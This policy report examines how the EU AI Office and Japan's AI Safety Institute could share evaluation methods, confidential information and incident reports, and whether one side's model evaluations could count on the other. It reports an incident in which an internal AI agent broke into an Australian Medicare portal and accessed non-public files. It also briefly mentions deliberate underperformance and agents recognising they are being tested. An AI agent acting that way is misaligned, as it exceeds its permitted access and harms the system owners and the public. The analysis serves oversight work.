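Human graders disagree with each other as well as with automated graders. In February 2025, a model gave similar answers in English and French about disabling copyright protection. The French grader thought the answer was detailed enough to help someone do it, but the English grader did not. South Korea's four reviewers often disagreed, and sometimes changed their minds when they saw a response again.

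The AI Office and J-AISI could separate these causes by changing one thing at a time. The easiest check would be for each to grade a sample of the other's logs without seeing the original grades. If the gap disappeared, the graders would be the likely cause. If it remained, they could rerun some tasks with identical settings and tools, then ask bilingual experts to compare the translations. This procedure is inferred from the exercises and is not official, but it follows how the pilot team traced its gap on GSM8K.

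### The guidance of July 2026

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) when its members met in Seoul in July, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Reuters had reported in April that the UK would publish best practice on evaluating models at that meeting, in *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). The guidance is mainly for outside evaluators who assess models for businesses and governments, according to *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

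Much of the advice deals with problems the joint tests ran into. Evaluators comparing models should always score responses the same way. Whether they should also use identical instructions depends on their purpose. If they want to know the most a model can do, they may need to adapt the instructions to each model, as the US team did in the pilot. They should record those choices along with the model version, provider and settings, and keep the full logs.

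The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also advises evaluators to check machine judges' grades against human grades on a representative sample, start with small runs, and report the uncertainty in their results. It recommends using a power analysis, where possible, to choose the number of tasks.

The Network also recommends dividing the tasks into separate sets. Evaluators explore with a handful, use 70–80% to improve their instructions and settings, and keep the remaining 20–30% for the final score. Otherwise they may tune the instructions and settings to the same tasks they score and get an inflated result. But scoring fewer tasks makes small tests even less precise. If each institute in the invented example kept only 50 of its 200 tasks for the final score, the standard error of the gap would double to about 10 points. The Network calls the percentages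 a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of tasks matters more.

The guidance does not cover agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, or how to interpret results. It therefore leaves out most of what the Network tested in 2025, although many of its practices would still apply. For example, an AI Office and J-AISI test of jailbreaks in Japanese would need extra rules. UK AISI reported that members would next work on more guidance, particularly for agents. UK AISI's account of the Seoul meeting does not mention a fourth joint exercise.

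UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that members supported clear and repeatable methods but had also not agreed on how flexible a standard report template should be. The AI Office's Safety Unit contributed to the wider discussion through a Network series on best practice, according to *What information should AI evaluators share?* by ISED, Canada's industry department.

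The EU has a particular reason to want common methods because its Code of Practice requires evaluations to be reproducible and to have internal and external validity. Other people should be able to repeat the test, its result should not come from a flaw in the design, and the finding should hold outside the laboratory. A joint exercise is a good way to check reproducibility and internal validity. External validity is harder to check, especially if an agent can tell that it is in a simulation.

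### Why a joint test is not a certificate

None of the three exercises certified a model as safe. When the Network published the February 2025 results, it warned readers not to treat them as a sign that a model was unsafe or "appropriate for release". The institutes chose models and tasks to help them compare methods, and they set no passing score. They also did not disclose which model got which result, so a buyer could not have used the findings to choose between Mistral Large and Gemma 2.

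The exercises were also easier to arrange than some tests a government might want. They used models that were already available, whereas the UK and US institutes have tested unreleased models under separate agreements with developers. And the institutes had to explain their disagreements only to one another, while a company facing a fine could challenge the translation, the settings and the graders.

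## What information could the two bodies share?

The AI Office and J-AISI can share their own testing methods without any special agreement, but the AI Office needs a legal basis before it sends J-AISI a company's confidential information. The EU AI Act lets the AI Office exchange such information with foreign "regulatory authorities", and it is unclear whether J-AISI is one. Japanese law and J-AISI's promises to developers are the main limits on what J-AISI can send the AI Office.

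### From published methods to unfixed flaws

Published methods are the easiest to share. Anyone can read J-AISI's guides or download a public benchmark, so the main cost is translation.

Private test questions need more care, mainly because developers may train models on them, perhaps by accident, if they reach the internet. A high score then shows very little. Each body can share questions it wrote itself, though a university or contractor may own the rights to others. The two bodies would also have to agree whether J-AISI may run the questions on a developer's servers, where the developer could record them. The Commission can order a provider to switch off its logs during an evaluation, but J-AISI can only request this.

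Summary results reveal little about any one company if they cover many models. With only two open-weight models, as in some of the Network's exercises, an outsider could repeat the test and work out which model got which score.

The sensitivity of a named model's test results depends on how the testers got access to the model. J-AISI can test an open-weight model itself, so the AI Office would have little reason to withhold its results. But if the Office had used its legal powers to examine an unreleased model, sharing the results might reveal how the model works or that the Office was considering action against the provider.

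Incident reports are harder to share because they mix different kinds of information. A single report might include an account of what went wrong, details of the provider's security and the names of some of its customers. The Office could share parts of a report more easily than the whole.

Details of a dangerous capability or an unfixed security flaw are the most sensitive, since a thief could use them directly. One example is the exact prompts that make a model help with a biological weapon. Even if the law allows it, the Office should send such details only if J-AISI can store them safely. A flaw usually becomes less sensitive once the developer fixes it, and a description may then help other developers avoid the same mistake.

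### What Article 78 protects

The main confidentiality rules are in Article 78 of the EU AI Act, which applies to the Commission (and so the AI Office), national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act. They must all protect trade secrets and other confidential business information, including source code. They must also protect investigations and audits, public and national security, legal proceedings and classified information. The Digital Omnibus did not amend the Article, according to the text in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026).

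A provider's consent removes only some of the obstacles to sharing information, because a provider can let J-AISI see its trade secrets but cannot waive a member state's security interests or the Office's need to keep an investigation confidential.

Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, and must delete it once they no longer need it. Deletion would do little to protect the data if J-AISI could keep a copy indefinitely, so an arrangement should hold it to a similar rule.

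A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argued that companies can claim trade secrecy under the Act with little evidence, and that the claim alone is often enough to obstruct access or delay enforcement. This is less convincing for the AI Office's own requests, now that the Commission can fine a provider for refusing them, but it is a more serious problem for sharing with Japan. If a company marked its whole file as secret, officials would have to check which claims were justified before sending anything to J-AISI, and no duty to share requires them to do so.

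An extra restriction applies to information about AI systems, such as chatbots, that the Office collects under its new powers in Article 75a. The Office can use this information only for the purposes of the AI Act. Helping J-AISI investigate a risk that also exists in Europe might qualify, but helping it write a guide for Japanese companies probably would not. The restriction does not cover what the Office learns about models under Articles 91 and 92.

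Article 78(4) gives some support for sending Japan a brief warning, but relying on it to forward a confidential file would be risky. It preserves the authorities' existing rights and duties to exchange information and issue warnings, "including in the context of cross-border cooperation", but does not create new powers. "Cross-border" may also refer only to borders inside the EU, since Recital 167, the part of the Act's preamble on confidentiality, refers to cooperation "on Union and national level".

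### Is J-AISI a "regulatory authority"?

The fifth paragraph allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with "regulatory authorities of third countries" (countries outside the EU) where this is necessary and consistent with international and trade agreements. The EU side must first conclude a confidentiality arrangement "guaranteeing an adequate level of confidentiality". No court is known to have ruled on the paragraph, so whether it applies to J-AISI is an open legal question.

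On a narrow reading, J-AISI does not qualify because it does not regulate anyone. The drafters could have written "public authorities", which would clearly have included it. This paragraph is also an exception to a duty of secrecy, and EU courts tend to read exceptions strictly.

On a broader reading, J-AISI could count as a "regulatory authority" because of what it does for the Japanese government. The AI Act does not define the term, and countries supervise technology in different ways. J-AISI is a public body that helps the government carry out its AI policy, and its guides influence how companies behave. Japan has no dedicated AI regulator, so on the narrow reading the EU might have nobody in Japan with whom to discuss a confidential finding about a dangerous model, which the drafters are unlikely to have wanted.

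The narrow reading fits the words better. The broader reading has a sensible purpose, but the narrow one would still allow some confidential exchange because Japan has regulators for particular subjects, such as personal data and online platforms. The AI Office could send information to one of these regulators and let it use J-AISI as a technical adviser. The confidentiality arrangement would have to cover J-AISI explicitly. Otherwise, sharing information this way would look like an attempt to avoid the rule.

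### Can a non-binding text guarantee confidentiality?

Even if J-AISI qualified, the planned arrangement might not give the necessary guarantee. A document with the same legal disclaimer as the cable memorandum probably could not "guarantee" anything by itself. The word "concluded", a treaty term, also suggests that the text should be binding.

On the other hand, the Act requires an "arrangement", the EU's usual term for a non-binding document between authorities, and the level of confidentiality only has to be "adequate". This can be read as a test of whether the information is safe in practice. The guarantee could then come partly from Japanese law, and the arrangement would explain which law protects the information and how J-AISI will handle it.

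This second view seems reasonable for ordinary business information, provided that Japanese law protects it. For the most sensitive material, a short binding confidentiality agreement would be safer. The Commission could not conclude one without the Council, but the rest of the cooperation could start before the agreement is in place.

### What protects information in Tokyo?

Staff at the IPA, J-AISI's parent agency, have a legal duty not to reveal secrets they learn at work, even after they leave. This is probably the best assurance Japan can offer, because it applies whether or not the arrangement is binding. But it mainly protects against leaks by individuals, and would not necessarily stop the IPA itself from giving a document to one of the many ministries that support J-AISI. Outside researchers who work on J-AISI's projects may have different duties.

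Japan's information disclosure law for agencies like the IPA lets anyone request documents an agency holds, which would include a report from the AI Office. The agency can refuse if disclosure would harm a company's legitimate interests or damage trust with another country or an international organisation. It can also withhold information that a company gave voluntarily on the reasonable condition that it stay confidential. However, these protections for companies do not apply where disclosure is necessary to protect people's lives, health or property. A journalist could argue that this exception covers a serious AI incident, so J-AISI should agree to consult the AI Office before answering a request for one of its reports.

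Developers share information with J-AISI only on terms they accept. J-AISI's memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI may set some of those terms, but their confidentiality clauses do not appear to be public. If those clauses forbid J-AISI from sharing information with others, it would need the company's consent before telling the AI Office about a test result, even if the Office could have demanded that result from the company directly.

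Companies have good reason to want such a clause, since the Commission can fine them. The AI Office could promise not to use information from J-AISI as evidence, but its officials would still know what it said and could use their own powers to ask the company for the same documents. J-AISI would then, in effect, have started an investigation by sharing the information.

Companies might also see J-AISI's letters to the AI Office. When the Office investigates an AI system, the company behind it has a right to see the Office's file, under negotiated terms. The Council of the EU text of the Omnibus excludes correspondence between the Office and member states' authorities from this right, but does not mention correspondence with foreign bodies. The Office could therefore withhold a letter from J-AISI only if it counted as confidential information.

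### Personal data

Test scores rarely identify anyone, but incident reports and chat logs can contain names, email addresses and private conversations. EU law restricts sending such personal data abroad. The simplest solution is an adequacy decision, a finding by the Commission that another country protects personal data well enough to receive it without extra safeguards.

The EU and Japan have had a mutual data-transfer scheme since January 2019, but it applies only to private-sector transfers, according to MLex's *Japan, EU data-protection chiefs agree to expand data-flow arrangement to academia* (2025). J-AISI is part of a public agency, so it almost certainly falls outside the scheme.

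In September 2025, the two sides finished talks on extending the scheme to academia and research. They promised to intensify talks on the public sector and review progress by year-end. Officials exchanged views in December, according to the Personal Information Protection Commission's *2026年度行政事業レビューシート* (2026), a review of spending by Japan's data-protection authority. Yet in May 2026 the EU-Japan Digital Partnership Council was still confirming an "intention to intensify" the public-sector talks, and no later progress is known. Japan and the UK had at least set a target of spring 2026 for extending their own scheme to academia, research and the public sector.

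The research extension should help universities that work with J-AISI. It might also help J-AISI, if the final decision treats a government testing body as a research institution.

EU law also lets public authorities send personal data abroad under an administrative arrangement if it gives the people concerned enforceable rights and a data-protection supervisor authorises it. The bodies that oversee company auditors in Germany and the United States appear to have chosen this route. In January, the EDPB (2026), the board of EU data-protection authorities, decided not to issue an opinion on their arrangement because it had already given one on the same matter in 2021. The AI Office and J-AISI could try something similar, but they would need to find the enforceable rights in Japanese law because a text with no legal effect cannot create them.

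For most purposes it would be easier to remove the personal data. J-AISI doesn't need to know whose records were in a database to study how an AI agent broke into it. Personal data is harder to remove from chat logs, because people reveal their identities in ways that a search for names will miss.

### Classified information

Some findings about weapons or cyberattacks may be classified, and the EU and Japan are still working on general rules for exchanging such material. At their July 2025 summit, EU and Japanese leaders welcomed the start of formal negotiations on a Security of Information Agreement. It is unclear how far the talks have progressed. The ministers' May 2026 digital statement does not mention them, though security officials mainly handle the subject.

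Agreements of this kind usually set out how each side's security markings correspond, who may read the documents and how to send them. Even with an agreement in force, J-AISI would need suitable computers and staff with security clearance. The government that classified the information would normally also have to approve its release.

An agreement would also not cover many dangerous findings. If a developer finds that its model can help attack a power grid, that finding is not classified unless a government classifies it. Until then, the AI Office would have to protect it as confidential information under Article 78, and the uncertainty over J-AISI's status would remain.

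### What slow notice cost Australia

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent hacked an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It accessed public and non-public files, as Coker reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026). OpenAI did not tell the agency that runs the portal until September.

The agent was internal, lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and had been assigned to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed the delay from emails and text messages released in parliament.

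| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
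| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the incident | 92 |

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or personal information, so the direct harm was probably small. But the flaw let an outsider send commands to the server without a password. It stayed open for about 12 weeks after the agent used it, and a criminal could have found it during that time.

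Most of the delay came before anyone in the government knew about the incident. OpenAI discovered it during a review of billions of agent runs, then took about four more weeks to report it. Sharing information between two safety institutes could not have helped until one of them heard about the breach.

The Australian government also lost time. OpenAI sent its message to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where it went unnoticed for almost 36 hours. Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the email nine days after it arrived, even though the institute was part of the same government. J-AISI could easily wait longer for news from Brussels if nobody there were responsible for telling it.

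According to Uuk, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, has warned that such incidents are often international and likely to recur. OpenAI's and Anthropic's answers to the Commission's November questions might also reveal effects in Japan.

### A test case: an incident in both places

Suppose a provider tells the AI Office that its AI agent has broken into a payment company with customers in France and Japan. The provider has not yet fixed the weakness in the agent's safeguards. Its report explains how the attack worked and names several customers.

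On the first day, the Office should ask the provider whether it has told anyone in Japan and whether J-AISI may see the report. Consent would avoid most of the argument about trade secrets and J-AISI's legal status. The provider could also send the report to J-AISI directly, which might be even faster. If the Office put the consent question on its standard incident form, officials would not have to negotiate consent during an emergency.

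If the provider refused or did not answer, the Office could probably still send a short warning that users in Japan might be at risk. Naming the provider would make the warning more useful, but the provider might regard its involvement as confidential. The Office would have to weigh that claim against the danger to users, and Article 78(4) would give the Office some support.

The table shows how the rules apply to each part of the case. The answers are inferences, since no signed arrangement or known court ruling settles them.

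| Information | May the AI Office tell J-AISI? | When | Whose consent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A warning that people in Japan may be at risk | Probably, if it contains no trade secrets | The same day | Nobody's, but the Office should inform the provider |
| The report without personal data | Yes, with consent, if this would not harm an investigation or security; otherwise only if J-AISI meets the conditions in Article 78 | As soon as the provider agrees | The provider's |
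| How the attack worked | On the same conditions, through a secure channel | After the fix, or earlier if people in Japan need it to defend themselves | The provider's, and perhaps the payment company's |
| Customers' names | Not under the current adequacy scheme | Only if J-AISI really needs them and another legal route exists | The provider's consent would not be enough |
| The Office's plans for an investigation | Normally no | After it publishes a decision | The provider's consent would not be enough |
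| Classified details | Not without suitable security rules | Once those rules are in place | The government that classified them |

If the provider refused consent and J-AISI did not count as a regulatory authority, the Office could approach a Japanese regulator, such as the Personal Information Protection Commission for a leak of customer data. The regulator would still need a confidentiality arrangement with the EU side that met the conditions in Article 78, so the two sides should agree on one before an incident happens.

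That authority also led the drafting of a common format for sharing enforcement cases, which a working group of G7 data-protection authorities adopted in December 2025, according to the Personal Information Protection Commission. An equally simple form for AI incidents could list the date, the model, the countries affected, whether the flaw has been fixed, and who is allowed to read the form.

The AI Office and J-AISI would also need to agree which incidents to report to each other. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident depends on harm, such as a death or serious damage to property, so a breach like the Medicare one might not meet it. The two bodies could also report near misses in which an agent got into a system without permission but apparently did little damage. Each side should name an official to read these reports at weekends, given the time difference and what happened to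 OpenAI's email in Canberra.

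## Could an audit or evaluation done on one side count on the other?

A model evaluation done in Japan can already serve as evidence in the EU, but only a binding treaty could allow it to replace a step that EU law requires. Such a treaty would change little for general-purpose models, because the AI Act does not require them to pass an outside audit or obtain a certificate. Japan has no compulsory test for AI models, so a Japanese ministry or customer is free to rely on a European result.

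### Four degrees of alignment

The easiest form of alignment is a shared vocabulary, in which each side knows what the other means by terms such as "serious incident" or "independent evaluator". A few officials can produce one by comparing two documents line by line. The Japan AI Safety Institute has already done this with the United States. In 2024, it published two "crosswalks" between Japan's AI Guidelines for Business and the AI Risk Management Framework of NIST, the US standards agency, one comparing terms in April and one comparing contents in September.

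With shared test methods, the two bodies would also use the same tasks, settings and grading rules, so their scores would be comparable. The Network's joint tests showed that this takes a lot of work, even with a single public model.

A further step would be for the AI Office to accept a Japanese test report as evidence, giving it weight while staying free to disagree or test again. The Office would have to trust the testers and see their logs, but it would not need a new law, because a provider can include any test report in the documentation it sends the Office. A thorough report might spare the provider an official evaluation, since one of the Office's two grounds for testing a model is that the documents leave compliance unclear. A report that raised concerns could prompt an official evaluation but could not replace it.

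Under legal mutual recognition, the EU would have to accept a Japanese body's result and could not make the company repeat the assessment. This requires a treaty, written requirements to assess against, and a procedure for approving assessors and removing those that do poor work.

| Degree of alignment | What it takes | Could the planned arrangement provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Shared vocabulary | A comparison of terms, kept up to date | Yes |
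| Shared test methods | Common tasks, settings, grading rules and translations | Yes, if both bodies put staff on it |
| Acceptance as evidence | Trust in the testers, full logs and the developer's consent | It could encourage this but not require it |
| Legal mutual recognition | A binding treaty, legal requirements and approved assessors | No |

The arrangement will almost certainly be non-binding, which explains the last two answers. It could describe what a useful test report contains. The AI Office could say that it will normally read such reports, but it could not promise to agree with them.

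### What a provider must show in the EU

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them with standardised and up-to-date methods, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

The Code of Practice turns these duties into procedures. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the Commission and the AI Board consider the Code adequate for showing compliance, and that signing it should reduce paperwork. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that providers can also demonstrate compliance by other appropriate methods. Under the Code's own terms, adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

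Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, name four risks that every signatory must examine:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour

The evaluations must measure the worst a model can do. Testers must elicit at least as much capability from the model as a relevant attacker could, and guard against the model deliberately underperforming. Where appropriate, they should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code gives at least 20 business days as a suitable period for most evaluations.

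Signatories to the Code must normally use independent outside evaluators as well as their own. They are exempt if the model is at least as safe as a suitable reference model, or if they searched early and could not appoint anyone qualified. The outside evaluators need expertise in the risk, good information security and an agreement to protect any commercial secrets they see. They must not depend on the provider financially, operationally or through its management. The Code does not restrict evaluators by nationality or location, so a Japanese university, a testing company or perhaps J-AISI itself could do the work.

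The Code also requires signatories, when they list possible risks, to take account of relevant information from the AI Office, its Scientific Panel and other initiatives the Office has endorsed for this purpose. It gives the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, as the Network was then called, as an example. By endorsing the Network's findings, or J-AISI's, the Office could give them a role in EU compliance without a treaty.

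Auditing has a smaller role. Signatories must assign someone, such as a head of internal audit, to assure the board that the company's risk processes are adequate. External auditors support that person only "where appropriate", according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists this "risk assurance" among four responsibilities that providers must allocate. The assurance is mainly for the company's own board. A Japanese auditor could provide it, and the AI Office might want to read the result, but these provisions would not oblige the Office to accept the auditor's conclusion.

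### What Japan's guides cover

J-AISI's main document on testing is the Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety* (2024). Version 1.20, of 7 July 2026, updates the evaluation perspectives and example test items for AI agents. The latest English edition appears to be version 1.10, the Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025), which predates the agent material. Translating version 1.20 from Japanese would be a cheap first step in any work on shared methods.

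The companion guide on red teaming reached version 1.10 in March 2025, according to the Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026). J-AISI tried the method on a prototype system and attached the detailed procedures and reports so that companies could copy the steps.

Companies still found it hard to turn the guides into tests, so in September 2025 J-AISI released a free evaluation tool, with its source code and datasets, that they can adapt to their own products. A task force of about ten companies has since discussed how to improve it. Its members include NTT, NEC, Fujitsu, Preferred Networks and Microsoft (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2026). J-AISI hopes the tool will also make Japan's approach easier to explain to foreign institutes. The AI Office could run the tool on a model it already knows, and would learn more from that than from another meeting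 about the guides.

The AI Guidelines for Business are broader. Two ministries publish these voluntary guidelines for companies that develop, provide or use AI, and J-AISI helps run the group that updates them. Version 1.2 came out in March 2026. The guidelines deal with how a company manages AI risks, so they are closer to the Code's rules on governance than to its rules on testing.

| | EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | J-AISI's guides |
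|---|---|---|
| What is tested | General-purpose models with systemic risk | AI systems, such as a chatbot built on a model |
| Main risks | Weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and manipulation, plus others the provider identifies | Safety, fairness, privacy, security and transparency |
| Who tests | The provider and, in most cases, independent outsiders | Mainly the system's developer or provider |
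| What is reported | A safety framework and a report on each model, sent to the AI Office; first reports of serious incidents within 2 to 15 days | Nothing compulsory; the red teaming guide includes model reports |

The tests' different subjects matter because a chatbot's filter can block a dangerous request that the underlying model would answer in full. J-AISI's method could fairly give the chatbot a good result, but the AI Office would also want to know what the model could do without the filter.

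The two sides cover some of the same risks, including security. Privacy and discrimination are among the examples that the Code's signatories must draw on when they list possible risks, so Japanese tests on those subjects would be useful. The biggest gap is in measuring extreme abilities, such as how much a model would help someone build a biological weapon. J-AISI's guides are mostly about making ordinary products safe to use, and a company could follow them carefully without measuring those abilities.

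### Which standards could both sides use?

Ministers most often mention the Hiroshima AI Process as common ground between the EU and Japan. In April 2024, the EU-Japan Digital Partnership Council wanted to use it as the basis for making the two sides' AI frameworks work together. The OECD has run the process's reporting framework since early 2025. Companies that develop advanced AI answer a standard set of questions about how they identify risks, test models and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes their answers.

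Readers in Brussels and Tokyo can use the same set of company answers to the Hiroshima reporting framework, which makes it a good basis for a shared vocabulary. The AI Office could also use a company's answers to decide what to ask next. But participation is voluntary, companies report on themselves, and the OECD does not test their models, so a Hiroshima report is weak evidence that a model is safe.

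Certification to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, comes closer to an audit. An outside certification body can check whether a company follows the standard. A related standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for certification bodies, which should help a certificate mean much the same in Japan as in the EU. J-AISI staff have chaired the committees drafting the Japanese versions of ISO/IEC 42006 and of ISO/IEC 42005, which covers assessing an AI system's impact.

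This kind of certificate covers how a company is managed, not how a particular model behaves, and a well-managed company can still release a dangerous model. The certificate would support the governance parts of a provider's file in the EU. The Code lets signatories rely on international standards as far as they cover its provisions, but no such standard yet covers the whole safety chapter.

An international committee is writing ISO/IEC 42007, a general framework for assessing whether AI systems meet requirements, as well as standards on AI testing and red teaming. J-AISI staff help run the Japanese side of this work. If European and Japanese experts put the same test method into an international standard, both the Code and J-AISI's guides could refer to it, and neither side would have to adopt the other's document.

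The EU is also writing its own standards through CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies. A company that follows a harmonised standard, one the EU has officially adopted for this purpose, is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Neither a J-AISI guide nor an ISO certificate creates that presumption by itself. The Council of the EU text of the Digital Omnibus lists late standards among the reasons compliance has been harder than expected.

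J-AISI staff have discussed the state of the standards with the chair and vice-chair of the European committee, and exchanged views on AI certification with Germany's accreditation body. They have also studied "joint certification" as part of a government programme meant to find a "winning scenario for Japan". In May 2026, the EU-Japan Digital Partnership Council welcomed plans to make Japan's industrial standards committee a companion body of CENELEC. That could let Japan see European drafts earlier, although European members would still decide the text.

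### Certificates for high-risk systems

Legal recognition is more realistic for high-risk AI systems than for general-purpose models, because some high-risk systems will need a certificate from an outside body. The final Omnibus text (Council of the European Union, 2026) delays the requirements for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses, such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

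Under the AI Act, a body established in another country may do the work of an EU notified body if the EU has an agreement with that country and the body meets the same requirements as its EU counterparts or ensures an equivalent level of compliance, according to the European Commission's *Article 39* page. The recital reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's *Article 39* page supports making mutual recognition easier, in line with the EU's commitments at the World Trade Organization. No agreement between the EU and Japan is known to cover assessments under the AI Act.

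Even with such an agreement, recognition would help only some companies. Among the sensitive uses, only biometric systems, such as facial recognition, may currently need an outside assessor. A Japanese maker of a recruitment tool would assess its own system against the EU's requirements, so there would be no Japanese certificate to recognise. Makers of products such as medical devices would benefit more.

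The qualifications a Japanese assessor needs would depend on the work. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) examines how the choice of procedure affects the skills assessment bodies need. The Omnibus adds a list of codes that defines which types of AI each body may assess. An agreement with Japan would probably have to use the same codes, since a laboratory that tests medical software well may know little about facial recognition.

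Article 39 does not apply to general-purpose models, which need no such certificates. The EU would have to both change the AI Act and sign a treaty to let J-AISI's approval of a model replace the Commission's own assessment.

### How the EU and Japan have recognised each other's checks

The EU and Japan signed a mutual recognition agreement in April 2001. It took effect in January 2002 and covers four sectors: telecommunications and radio equipment, electrical products, laboratory tests on chemicals, and the manufacture of medicines.

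For radio and electrical equipment, the agreement left each side's rules as they were. A Japanese body can certify that a product meets European rules before the manufacturer ships it, and a European body can do the same for Japanese rules. Each government designates competent bodies on its own territory, and a joint committee registers them. Either side can challenge a body it no longer trusts. For medicines, the two sides go further and accept each other's factory inspections, because they regard their rules on good manufacturing practice as equivalent.

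The AI Office and J-AISI lack most of what makes recognition work. There are no designated bodies for general-purpose models, and J-AISI's guides are not legal requirements. Recognition is also normally an exchange in which each side gives up a repeat check at its border. Japan has no compulsory AI check to give up, so the EU would make nearly all the concessions.

The current talks on internet-connected devices are a closer parallel. Japan's JC-STAR is a voluntary security label run by the IPA, J-AISI's parent agency, while the EU's Cyber Resilience Act is mandatory for manufacturers. In April 2024, while Japan was still developing its label, ministers agreed to keep promoting compatibility between the two. Two years later, they were working to align the schemes and described mutual recognition only as "potential". Security requirements for these devices, such as having no default password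 that everyone knows, are fairly stable, while methods for testing advanced AI change much faster.

Electronic signatures are at an earlier stage. The two sides have begun to discuss how to verify each other's accredited signature providers, aiming to recognise signatures through "trusted lists". These are official lists of approved providers that software can check automatically. Even without a treaty, the EU and Japan could each publish a similar list of AI evaluators whose independence and security they had checked. Developers could then find an evaluator faster, and the AI Office would still judge each report for itself.

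The pilot project on student records is more encouraging because it showed that digital credentials from one side could work on the other despite different rules and technical designs. But officials were testing whether a record was genuine and readable, which is easier than agreeing on whether an AI model is safe enough.

### A Tokyo developer enters the EU market

Suppose a company in Tokyo has trained a large language model and used J-AISI's guides and free tool to test a chatbot built on it. The company also has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and has filed a Hiroshima report. It now wants to offer the model in the EU.

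A company's duties under the AI Act depend largely on how much computing power it used to train its model. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and so systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Below that level, the company would normally have only the basic duties of every provider, and Article 55 would not require it to evaluate systemic risks. Its J-AISI tests might reassure European customers but have little legal importance.

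Many Japanese developers may be in this position. As of April 2026, the Commission's list of signatories included none of the Japanese companies named in J-AISI's task force, though it did include Microsoft. Some of these Japanese companies may not have a model that the safety chapter covers, and others may prefer to show compliance in another way.

If this model is above the threshold, the company must notify the Commission and appoint a representative in the EU. If it signs the Code, it must also have its safety framework approved internally at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. Its existing documents would help as follows.

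| What the company has | How it helps in the EU | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Results from J-AISI's tool | Evidence on the chatbot's safeguards, especially in Japanese | Tests of the model itself, with fewer safeguards |
| A red teaming report | A record of attacks tried and weaknesses found | Proof that the testers matched a capable attacker |
| An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Evidence of who is responsible for managing risk | Evidence about this particular model |
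| A Hiroshima report | A ready description of policies, useful for drafting the framework | Detail, and any outside check |
| Earlier assessments of systemic risk | Reusable where they are still appropriate | Any of the four named risks they left out |

The company would probably have to redo the evaluations of dangerous abilities, which are the most expensive part. It would also need outside evaluators, unless an exception applied. If it held a public call for 20 business days and then gave the evaluators another 20, that alone would take eight weeks. It could have saved most of that time by hiring evaluators who met the Code's conditions for the original tests in Japan.

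One exception could suit a developer whose model is well behind the leaders. The developer can skip outside evaluation of a risk if its model scores no higher than a safe reference model on suitable benchmarks and has no other feature that makes it more dangerous. The developer would need detailed knowledge of the reference model, so an earlier model of its own would be the easiest choice. A benchmark that the AI Office and J-AISI built together could be valuable, because both would already know what it measured.

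If J-AISI had tested the model itself, its report might count as the independent external evaluation. J-AISI would have to show expertise in each risk and suitable security, and the company would have to give it enough access. J-AISI still lists building its own evaluation capacity as a future aim, so for now a specialised company or university may be a safer choice.

The company first decides whether its evidence is good enough, and it is responsible for that decision. The AI Office then assesses the evidence and can ask for more or test the model itself. If a dispute ends in a fine, the Court of Justice can review the fine. J-AISI has no formal say at any stage, but with the company's consent it could explain its methods to the Office, which could quickly clear up a misunderstanding.

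### Is recognition worth pursuing?

The main argument for recognition is cost. Two sets of evaluations use twice as much computing power and expert time as one, and people qualified to test for biological or cyber risks are scarce. A large American developer can afford the duplication more easily than a Japanese start-up. Repeating a test can also add risk, because each new group of testers may need access to a version of the model with few safeguards.

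The AI Office and J-AISI would also need to agree on a testing method to get consistent results. If they gave the same model different results, the company would not know what to fix and the public would not know whom to believe. Recognition would not remove the disagreement, because it would only oblige one side to accept a result that its own tests might contradict.

Unequal rigour is a strong reason for caution about accepting the other side's evaluations. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) warns that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time, which can make their results less reliable. It also criticises the Code for calling for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice. Two reports could therefore follow the same method and differ greatly in quality.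 If the EU had to accept both, developers would have a reason to choose the less demanding tester.

The EU would also lose some control under a treaty, because the Commission would depend on a body with weaker powers for decisions it has to defend in court. A recognised result could go out of date quickly, since developers change their models often and a result for one version may not hold for the next.

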